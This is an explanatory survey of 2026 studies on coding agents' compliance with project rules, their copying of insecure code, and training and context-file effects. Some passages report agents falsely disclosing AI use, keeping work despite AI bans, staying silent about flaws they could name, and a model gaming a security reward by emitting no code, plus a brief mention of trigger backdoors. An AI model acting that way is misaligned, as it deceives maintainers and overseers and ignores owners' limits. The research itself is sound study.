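SWE-CC, the October 2026 benchmark behind the earlier Django and SymPy examples, tests whether agents follow project rules. Truong and colleagues took the contributor documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, including pull request templates and files addressed to coding agents, and used Claude Opus 5 to split it into 1,759 individual rules. They kept a rule only if the project required it rather than recommended it, it governed something a contributor does, and an agent's work would show whether it had been broken. That left 823 rules, of which only 12 have a close counterpart in another project.

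Claude then turned each rule into a checker, a short program with two parts. The precondition picks out whatever the rule applies to, and the required outcome is a test that each of those items must pass. For SymPy's limit on the first line of a commit message, a simplified checker looks like this:

```python
def check_first_line(commit_messages):
    if not commit_messages:                        # precondition
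        return "not applicable"
    for message in commit_messages:
        if len(message.splitlines()[0]) > 71:      # required outcome
            return "violated"
    return "satisfied"
```

A first line of 41 characters passes and one of 93 fails. If the agent made no commit, the result counts as neither a pass nor a breach.

Most rules are hard to test exactly. For example, Django's convention is to write commit messages in the past tense, but no short program can reliably recognise English tenses. The checker instead looks for a first verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. Truong and colleagues label 64% of their checkers approximate in this sense. An approximate checker can still be accurate. The tense checker agreed with a human reading on 99.6% of 3,661 commit messages.

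Two software engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checkers and accepted 87.2% of them, weighted by the size of each project's rule set. About one checker in eight may therefore check its rule incorrectly, most often because its precondition is too broad. The main result doesn't seem to depend on the approximate checkers, because counting only the exact ones changed the compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points.

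### Most bugs fixed, 43% of rules broken

The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of past bugs in the same 12 projects. The agent had to fix the bug, commit its change and write the text of a pull request. Truong and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The prompt included links to the project's rules and told the agent to look at them before starting.

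Depending on the combination, agents resolved 74.6% to 94.4% of the tasks but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable rules, breaking 43.1% on average. Since every task is a bug fix, 304 of the 823 rules never applied, including most of those on retiring an old feature.

Truong and colleagues report that successful runs broke an average of 7.7 out of 22.6 rules, or 34%. This rate is lower than the 43.1% only because it includes rules that applied but that the checker couldn't judge, which the 43.1% leaves out. Judging them would often have required a type checker or a full test run. The published counts work out at about 18 judged rules per run, and 7.7 out of 18 is also 43%.

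The next table shows compliance by kind of rule. Ranges give the results for the two harnesses, and the last column comes from a second experiment, where the rules were in a local file.

| Kind of rule | Example | Followed | Followed with local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Don't raise the bare `Exception` class | 84% | 85–86% |
| Specialised changes | Keep data files under about 100 kB | 71–73% | 69–74% |
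| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` | 67–71% | 71–75% |
| Documentation | Describe every public function in the code | 62–63% | 61–63% |
| Commits | Write the message in the past tense | 60–63% | 87–90% |
| Code quality | Pass the project's formatting checks | 41–42% | 54–56% |
| Pull requests and releases | Add an entry to the list of changes | 36–40% | 52–59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose the AI tools used | 15–21% | 27–31% |

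Agents did best on style, which Truong and colleagues suggest models learn from their training code. Agents did worst on the rules that projects wrote specifically for AI contributions. There are only 37 of these rules, but they apply to almost every task, so they account for roughly two in five breaches. Without them, the overall breach rate would be about 33%.

An agent working alone could not have avoided some of these breaches. Eighteen checkers, most of them for AI rules, require something from a human, such as certification that a person has read and understood the change. An agent can't truthfully supply that, yet the benchmark scores these rules like any others.

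Just over half of the breaches in successful runs (50.3%) were of rules that can only be checked using the record of the agent's commands. For example, a project may require contributors to run its tests before they commit, and a patch looks the same whether or not the agent did so. But the benchmark also includes rules about disclosing how the work was done in this group, so careless working habits probably explain much less than half of the breaches.

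### The same rules in a local file

Although instructed to read the rules, agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved at least some of the text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled unusual characters.

In the second experiment, Truong and colleagues put all of a project's rules in one local file and told the agent to read it. Harnesses typically load context files automatically, but the agent had to open this file itself, which it did in 91.6% of runs. Average compliance rose by about nine points, to 64.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 67.0% in OpenHands, while the share of resolved tasks hardly changed. Successful runs broke 6.6 rules on average, down from 7.7.

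The gains varied widely. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna improved by 15.8 points and Kimi K2.5 by only 1.0, no doubt partly because Kimi opened the file in just 42.6% of its runs. Compliance improved most for rules about commits and did not change for documentation rules. Even the best combination broke 29% of the rules, so agents' failure to find the rules was only part of the problem.

### Bans, disclosure and human approval

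In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the worst group more closely. They collected 455 rules about AI from 102 open-source communities and built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, from 106 bug reports in 49 projects. Each task tests whether an agent meets one of four requirements: submit no AI-generated work, disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human. They tested Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

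The agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%) when nothing hinted that such rules existed. The researchers also quoted the rule in AGENTS.md. In a separate test, when an agent had broken a rule, they sent it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. Each range in the table covers the four agents, and the last column gives the share of runs that complied after that message.

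| Demand | Unaided | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't submit AI-generated work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

GPT-5.5 had the best unaided results for disclosure and checks, but it kept its contribution in all 30 runs where it received the message that the project banned AI work. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add a step but resist instructions to undo finished work. The samples are small. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and the human-approval results come from nine or ten runs per agent.

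The agents only prepared commits and a pull request description, so a real user could still decide not to send them, though this safeguard works only if the user knows about the ban.

Some disclosures of AI use were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, another company's model. In other runs, an agent ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been used. A script that only checks whether a disclosure is present would accept the wrong name.

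### Cosmetic rules and rules with consequences

Rules about language style and commits don't make up most of the breaches in SWE-CC. By the published counts, language style accounts for about 12% and commit rules for another 10%. Many of these rules hardly seem worth measuring. An 80-character first line in a SymPy commit harms nobody, `assertTrue` in the earlier Django patch behaves exactly like the required form, and a formatter can correct a program's layout automatically. A count that gives such rules the same weight as every other rule is a poor measure of code quality.

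Reviewers' objections to past changes are a better source of rules with consequences. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected such objections, discarded those about formatting, naming and spelling, and kept only requirements that a test can check by running the code. A language model then moved each requirement to a suitable place in another project and inserted a bug there. The researchers accepted a task only if the bug could be fixed both with and without breaking the rule. This produced 303 tasks in 75 Python projects.

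In one task, a function for exporting tables silently accepts a number type that the file format can't store. To pass the functional test, the function must raise an error. The reviewer's rule also requires the error message to name the unsupported type, which a user with a large table would need to find the problem.

Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) broke a rule stated in the prompt. When the prompt left the rule out, about half of the passing repairs broke it. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, broke 30% of the stated rules and 45% of the unstated ones. All four models fixed fewer bugs when the prompt stated the rule, with drops of 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points.

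GPT-5.5 most often broke rules about releasing resources, such as closing a file after use, and about extending a fix to similar cases. It followed 62–63% of these rules, compared with 82% of the rules about telling a missing value from an empty one. As in the security benchmarks, the task selection raises the failure rate. He and colleagues rejected any place in the code where every natural fix would have followed the rule, so the failure rate in ordinary bug fixes should be lower than a third.

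Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, left the rules in their original projects. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 1,787 rules from past review discussions to 495 real issues. One concerns a Django function that asks the operating system for exclusive use of a file. Simplified, an agent's version and the accepted one look like this:

```python
def lock(f, flags):                                # flawed
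    try:
        fcntl.flock(f, flags)
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def lock(f, flags):                                # repaired
    try:
        fcntl.flock(f, flags)
        return True
    except BlockingIOError:
        return False
```

`BlockingIOError` means that another program is using the file. `OSError` covers nearly any operating system error, such as when a disk doesn't support locks. With the flawed version, the rest of the program treats every such error as a sign that the file is busy and may wait forever. A test that tries one free file and one busy file passes with both versions.

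In another case of a broken convention, Django's developers tried to fix duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The change passed the tests, but they later reverted it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and the issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also added `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

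Depending on the agent, 36% to 43% of the patches in SWE-Shield broke at least one applicable rule. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules, with the strongest association for any agent only 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Showing agents the relevant rules and asking them to revise reduced violations, but most models then passed fewer tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of patches with violations fell from 37% to 31%. These figures are less reliable than those from SWE-CC or SWE-Gate because three language models decided each verdict by vote. In a sample, their judgments matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time.

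The three headline percentages also measure different things. SWE-CC's 43% is a share of rules. SWE-Gate's 34% is a share of working repairs, each with a single rule to follow. Yu and colleagues report a share of all patches, working or not, and count a patch as failing if it breaks any of several rules.

In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived 92 rules from research, developers' discussions and Python's style guides. One rule bans handlers that catch every exception without naming one. SWE-NFI doesn't test a project's own conventions. In 188 tasks, the researchers asked agents to improve existing code without changing what it did. The best agent preserved the required behaviour in only 70.0% of its valid outputs.

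Among the outputs that did preserve it, several agents matched or beat the original programmers' improvements to error handling and the use of libraries. None did so for program logic, where agents gained between 0.0 and 1.3 points and the programmers gained 1.5. That gap is tiny, since with 14 logic rules, even 1.5 points means only one more rule satisfied in about every five tasks. Xue and colleagues found little difference between capable agents and people on general good practice, provided that the agent didn't break the program.

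### What maintainers turn down

Public records give only a rough idea of how often projects reject agents' work for breaking conventions. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects had merged 71% of them. The researchers read 600 of the rejected ones and found that 38% were closed without meaningful review by a person. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed the project's automatic builds or tests. Licensing problems and ignored instructions from reviewers made up about 2%.

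Conventions may matter more often than a low count of convention-related rejections suggests. A failed automatic check may be a style check, and maintainers often give no reason for rejecting a pull request. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of the rejections it sampled. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that several of the main studies record the outcome of a pull request without measuring what reviewers objected to.

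Reviewers also repair breaches themselves. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from agents. They could attribute only 36% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or extra commits. The changes were commonly to add tests, fix the configuration of automatic checks or follow the project's conventions, and less often to correct the main function.

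*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 475 of 567 agent pull requests (84%) and 516 of 567 human ones (91%). According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nearly half of those merged agent pull requests had first needed human revision. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

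For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some disagreement reflected taste or changing standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

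Broken conventions account for only part of that half. METR's "code quality" category includes patches that ignored the project's standards, but maintainers also rejected some patches because they didn't really fix the bug or because they broke other code. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, which a human contributor normally could.

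The models date from 2024 and 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the remaining objections about quality and project standards.

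## Why agents produce such code

The best-tested cause is imitation. When a project's existing code is insecure, current agents write less secure new code, even when the task and instructions stay the same. Experiments on small models also show that insecure training examples lead to insecure output. The other proposed causes rest more on inference. Training that rewards only passing tests doesn't reward a model for choosing safe code over unsafe code, but no experiment has linked it to the flaws in current agents' code. Task descriptions omit decisions that secure code depends on, but this can't explain every failure. Agents can often identify a flaw in code they have just written, and it isn't clear why they don't use that knowledge while writing.

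### One task in two versions of a project

To test for imitation, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, kept the task, the instructions and the security tests fixed and changed only whether related code elsewhere in the project was secure. Comparing agents' work across different projects wouldn't reveal much about imitation, because secure and insecure projects also differ in age, language, difficulty and much else.

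The measure is the joint pass rate, written *J*⁺ when the related code is secure, *J*⁻ when it is insecure and *J*⁰ when there is none. The harm from insecure code is *J*⁰ − *J*⁻, and the benefit of secure code is *J*⁺ − *J*⁰. Together they add up to the gap, *J*⁺ − *J*⁻.

Sun and colleagues used two settings. In the first, an agent had to write a new web application in a folder beside up to five finished ones, which it didn't need for the task. The 96 tasks combined 24 application descriptions with four frameworks and covered seven types of weakness, including SQL injection, path traversal and badly protected passwords. They prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application and ran the functional tests on both to make sure they worked.

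The second setting used real C and C++ projects, such as the video library FFmpeg. The researchers blanked out a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked an agent to fill it in. They created 20 pairs of tasks, in which similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safeguard in one task and lacked it in the other.

One pair comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The missing code adds a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. Simplified, the flaw and its repair look like this:

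```c
int append_id(struct path *p, unsigned id) {       /* flawed */
    p->value[p->len++] = id >> 8;
    p->value[p->len++] = id & 0xff;
    return 0;
}

int append_id(struct path *p, unsigned id) {       /* repaired */
    if (p->len + 2 > sizeof p->value)
        return -1;                                 /* no room left */
    p->value[p->len++] = id >> 8;
    p->value[p->len++] = id & 0xff;
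    return 0;
}
```

The path is stored in a fixed-size buffer. If the path already fills it, code without a length check writes two bytes past the end, into memory that belongs to something else. A functional test with a short path passes with or without the check. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol read another OpenSC file that does a similar job for a different kind of card. It wrote a length check only in the version where that file had one.

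### How large the effect is

GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did the web tasks. Insecure neighbours lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 12.5 points.

In the C and C++ projects, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also tested, the gap averaged 35.4 points, and the smallest was 25. GPT-5.6 Sol again had the largest gap, falling from 91% with secure related code to 42% with insecure code.

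The web result is less certain for any single model. With 288 attempts per model in each condition, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about three points, so one model's drop of two to four points could be chance. The combined result is more convincing because all three models' rates moved in the expected direction in both comparisons. The C and C++ gaps are far too large to attribute to chance, although they come from only 20 pairs.

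Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider in the C and C++ projects because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill in a missing piece, while it can ignore a neighbouring application. That is plausible, but the settings also differ in other ways. For example, a C or C++ attempt counted as working if the project compiled, and as secure if one known attack failed.

The researchers also chose those tasks because the project contained very similar code elsewhere. They searched 804 past flaws, found a close enough match for 253, read about 50 by hand and kept 20. The 35-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for a feature unlike anything else in its project. In the web setting, the insecure neighbouring code had every weakness the researchers could build into it, which would be unusual in practice.

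Agents also seem to copy flawed ways of doing the job at hand, rather than becoming careless in general around bad code. In one experiment, the neighbours' flaws were in features that had no counterpart in the new application. The joint pass rate changed little and in no consistent direction, even though the researchers had told the agents to follow the neighbours' style. Going from one relevant neighbour to five strengthened both the harm from insecure ones and the benefit of secure ones.

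Memory can't explain the gap either, because an agent's memory is the same in both versions of a task. Agents may well have seen these public projects in training, and references to remembering the original code appeared in 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning records. In LSCBench, too, the leading models often reproduced a project's old vulnerable code from memory.

Sun and colleagues cite a New York University study of GitHub Copilot that predates coding agents. It found that a secure or vulnerable example in the prompt changed the security of the code Copilot suggested. Agents choose which files to read, but the new result shows that this doesn't prevent the same effect.

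### When following convention means copying a flaw

Project owners usually want new code to look like the old code, and many tell agents so. Sun and colleagues tested such an instruction, telling agents to "follow the same structure and code style". They also tested a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, and a general reminder to follow good security practice. The table shows the gap between secure and insecure versions of the C and C++ projects, across the five models.

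| Added instruction | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 49 |
| Follow the existing style | 39 | 55 |
| Warning about existing bugs, or security reminder | 11 | 32 |

The style instruction widened the gap for every model. The warning and the reminder each narrowed it for every model, but neither closed it. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the related code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it wasn't.

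In the web tasks, the style instruction doubled the harm that insecure neighbours did to GLM 5.3's results, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbours. The warning about bugs returned Claude Opus 5 to its level with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. All three also benefited less from secure neighbours with the warning than with the style instruction. The agents apparently responded to the warning by relying less on all existing code, when the useful response would have been to copy only the good parts.

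So following a project's conventions can conflict with writing secure code. An agent that imitates existing code will check the length of a path if the project does so everywhere, but will introduce a vulnerability if the project never does. The password leak in the syft example happened this way. SWE-CC showed that agents seldom open a project's written rules, so they often take their conventions from nearby code. A benchmark that rewards resemblance to existing code could then give its highest scores to agents that reproduce the project's flaws.

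The same finding gives project owners a reason to repair old flaws before they give agents new work. Sun and colleagues also warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for later ones, so that even the most capable agents could end up copying the flaws of one careless contributor. They tested only a single step of this cycle. Whether flaws accumulate over many changes would also depend on the reviews and repairs in between.

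### Flaws that agents can name

Sun and colleagues then questioned agents that had written vulnerable C or C++ code in an insecure project. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In another, they asked why it had written the code that way. They counted a review only if it named the specific flaw, and an explanation only if it explicitly mentioned following other code with a similar flaw. The last column gives the share of vulnerable solutions in which the agent had warned the user in its final message, before it was asked for a review.

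| Model | Named the flaw in review | Credited similar flawed code | Had warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, agents named the flaw in 69.9% of reviews and attributed 76.5% of the flawed choices to existing code. Two other models, measured only on how often they warned the user, did no better. Claude Opus 5 gave a warning in 5.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

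The results don't show that agents knowingly write insecure code. An agent asked about bugs will look for one, and it might notice the flaw for the first time when it rereads the code. The researchers don't report how often agents claimed to find the same flaw in safe code, so it is unclear how much of the 69.9% comes from a habit of suspecting missing checks.

The explanations are even weaker evidence, because a model that has to justify its code afterwards can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it wrote the code. Here the reason is credible because it agrees with the controlled comparison.

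Still, most of these failures weren't due to ignorance. The gains from a one-sentence reminder in LSCBench also suggest that agents have the relevant knowledge. Explanations for why they don't use it unprompted are inferences. Sun and colleagues think that agents put consistency with the project above security. Training may also have rarely rewarded agents for thinking about attackers. If so, the same gap should appear in tasks with no existing code to copy.

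### Requirements that the request leaves out

An agent can't apply a policy that nobody has told it about. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem, because an agent can follow a request exactly and still write unsafe code.

SWE-Gate, the clearest experiment on the effect of stating a rule, tested project conventions. Putting a reviewer's rule in the prompt cut breaches from about half of the working repairs to about a third. Some breaches therefore occurred because the rule was unstated, but most remained even with the rule in the prompt.

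The evidence is less direct for security policies. In LSCBench, agents did worst on weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, and in Ong and Vikati's test, they added little protection beyond what the request mentioned. Both results fit the explanation, but stated and unstated requirements also differ in difficulty, so neither isolates the effect of leaving a requirement unstated.

The C and C++ tasks, at least, show that agents fail even when no necessary information is missing. Sun and colleagues kept a task only if the project contained the information needed to recognise and fix the flaw. Writing past the end of a program's memory is also a flaw in any project, so nobody has to decide whether to allow it.

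### Insecure examples in training data

Language models learn to program mostly from public code, and some of that code is vulnerable. If a model learns to continue code the way people usually wrote it, it should repeat their mistakes about as often as they made them.

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two copies of a small model, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions, and the scanner Semgrep flagged 4.98% of them for quality problems. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on only those without flags or syntax errors. Both copies then had to write the same 551,641 functions.

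Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the output from the first copy and 2.16% from the second, a drop of about 63%. Removing a small share of the examples therefore reduced flagged output considerably, while the two copies remained about equally good at writing correct code.

This result has some limits. Of the 686 Semgrep rules, 582 concern security, so the percentages also include other kinds of problems. Semgrep both cleaned the training data and graded the output, so the second copy may have learned to avoid what Semgrep detects while keeping flaws Semgrep misses. Both copies had also learned from an enormous body of code before the experiment, which might explain some of the remaining 2.16%.

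In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with another scanner, Bandit, which flagged about 6% of 113,811 functions. When asked to look up a user in a database, the model trained on all the functions pasted the name into the SQL command, while the model trained on the cleaned set used placeholders. But the second model's query repeated the same condition many times and would have needed repair. The researchers tried only five requests, most of the answers were useless, and they call their own evidence weak.

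Other work mostly agrees. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that further training on vulnerability-free code made a model's output more secure and no less usable, while training on code that nobody had reviewed for security could have the opposite effect. The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure generated code. In one, researchers planted malicious training examples containing a trigger, and the trained model reproduced the malicious code whenever the trigger appeared.

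Experiments have shown the effect of training data in small models. It is reasonable to infer the same effect in the models inside today's coding agents, but outsiders can't test this by retraining those models on cleaned data. The effect also doesn't fully explain why agents write unsafe code. A model that has learned an unsafe habit from bad examples still writes safe code in a secure project, and it can often name the flaw in its unsafe code afterwards. It has evidently learned both ways of writing the code, and something other than the training data determines which one it uses.

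### What the reward leaves out

After learning from existing code, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same task, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the answers to that one task. Suppose a model writes the note importer four times, twice safely and twice with the path flaw, and all four pass the functional tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, every answer scores 1 and none has an advantage over another, so training does not favour the safe ones. If half of the reward depends on security instead, the safe answers score 1 and the flawed ones 0.5. Their advantages are +1 and −1, and training moves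 the model towards safe code.

Most public training sets for coding agents have no such security component. Wang and colleagues compare four of them, ranging from about 2,400 to 50,000 tasks, and report that all four mainly teach models to make functional tests pass.

Several groups have tried to train small models to write more secure code. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to spot vulnerabilities and used its output as a reward. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) taught a model written security rules, then rewarded it for passing both a code scanner and functional tests. The table shows separate results for function and security, before and after training.

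| Source | Model | Working and secure | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Du and colleagues | CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% → 21.9% | 39.4% → 41.8% |
| Wu, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% → 31.9% | 52.4% → 51.0% |
| Wu, Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% → 35.8% | 57.3% → 56.3% |
| Liu, Diwan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.0% → 52.0% | 79.9% → 82.4% and 68.5% → 66.4% |

The joint scores rose in every case, but only by two to four points, and function scores fell slightly or not at all. (The joint score in the first three rows gives partial credit for code that partly works, and the last row has two function scores because it covers two programming benchmarks.) Earlier training methods had reduced function scores much more. When Wu, Du and colleagues applied one of them, SafeCoder, to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the function score fell from 57.3% to 40.4% and the joint score from 32.5%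 to 20.2%.

Such training can look far more successful when only a scanner judges the code. On one benchmark scored this way, the model from Liu, Diwan and colleagues went from 39.6% secure code to 98.4%. On the benchmark that also runs the code, it gained only the four points shown in the table. The table's percentages are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, so the gain may be a single task.

Security rewards are also easy to exploit. Liu, Diwan and colleagues found that their model learned to write no code, because an empty answer contains no vulnerability. They changed the reward so that an answer to a secure-coding task earned full marks only if it contained code.

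*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of the security reward on two small models. The sources were a scanner, a model trained to score code, and the paper's own system, FALCON, which runs prepared attacks on the code and checks what happens. The other half of the reward always came from unit tests, which are functional tests for small pieces of code. The table gives the joint pass rate on tasks the models hadn't trained on.

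| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained scoring model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks on the running code | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Scanner and attacks | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Scoring model and attacks | 52.0% | 77.3% |

When the reward came from the scanner alone or the scoring model alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising during training, but its joint pass rate on new tasks eventually fell. Combining the two didn't solve the problem, but adding real attacks to either one helped.

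In a simpler approach, Wang and colleagues had a larger model solve tasks that came with both functional and security tests, then trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the solutions that passed both. On SusVibes, the share of the small model's solutions that worked rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share that were both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Four of its 24 working solutions were secure before training and 11 of 52 were afterwards, so the vulnerable share of working code hardly changed, from 83% to 79%. Most of the improvement came from the model getting better at programming. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on solutions that had passed only the functional tests, so it's unclear how much the security tests contributed.

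These experiments measure the effect of adding security to training, not whether rewarding functional tests made models insecure in the first place. The nearest evidence on that comes from Wu, Du and colleagues, who also trained the 7B model without the security reward. Its security score barely changed, from 47.6% to 48.1%, and its function score was 3.4 points higher than with the security reward. So leaving security out of the reward doesn't seem to have made the model's code less secure. But the rest of the reward was mainly for code that resembled the model's earlier answers, not for passing tests. A proper test would train two copies of a capable agent, one on functional tests alone and one on functional and security tests, and compare both with the model before training.

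## Whether written instructions to the agent help

Written instructions change how agents work. Agents run the commands that a project's instructions name, follow more of its conventions when given a list of them, and usually write safer code when asked to. But in real projects, they followed at most a third of the instructions that researchers could check. Instructions also haven't measurably improved agents' success at the task itself.

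### What context files contain

A context file is ordinary text that a project keeps beside its code. For an application that stores notes, it might look like this:

```markdown
# Notes
Server code is in `server/`, web pages are in `web/`.

- Run the tests with `uv run pytest` before you finish.
- Send every database query through `server/db.py`.
- Add a line to `CHANGES.rst` for each change users will notice.
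- Only a note's owner may read it, unless the owner has shared it.
```

The harness loads the instruction file when a session starts and adds its text to the prompt, along with the user's request. The model processes that text like any other part of the prompt, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, 59.6% had one. The median project had 818 words of instructions. About half of the statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions, commands and pointers to other documents. Roughly three-quarters of the instructions gave no reason.

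Few context files mention security. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files and classified a sample of 332 by hand. In the sample, 75.9% mentioned testing and 14.8% mentioned security. A file can mention security without saying who may read which record, so probably even fewer files state the policies that secure code depends on.

### Effect on solving tasks

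*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether context files help agents fix bugs and add features. The researchers ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects, with no context file and with a model-generated one. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, they also tested the developers' own files.

| Context file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
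|---|---|---|
| Generated, 300 tasks | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated, 138 tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, 138 tasks | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, and the tests covered only whether the code worked.

The agents did act on the files. They used `uv`, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Most of the files included an overview of the project's folders, but these overviews didn't help agents find the code they needed any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent couldn't learn from the project's general introduction, such as unusual conventions.

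*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. With the file always in the prompt, Claude Code succeeded in one more of its 45 attempts and Codex in one fewer of its 51. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri also read the attempts that narrowly failed and found that the agents had made programming mistakes that no fact in a context file would have prevented.

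One file did save time because it included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt on average, down from 3.7. Khatri also cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues in which context files shortened runs, so whether they lengthen runs may depend on the agent and the project.

### Which instructions agents follow

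Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared individual instructions in 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. The comparison covered 268 projects.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit and asked for a concrete action that would leave evidence in the commit. In the example above, the line about `CHANGES.rst` would qualify, but the line about running the tests wouldn't, because the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran them.

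For each instruction, another model wrote ten candidate scripts to check compliance. It also made up ten pairs of commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and those pairs overlapped by at least 60% with the pairs that a second script judged correctly. They obtained an accepted script for 4,123 instructions.

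Many scripts reported compliance when there was nothing to check, so the researchers ran each one only on commits that changed a relevant type of file. That left 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some.

| Kind of instruction | Number checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 62 | 70% |
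| Code details and style | 1,022 | 64% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60% |
| Security | 18 | 59% |
| Configuration | 99 | 56% |
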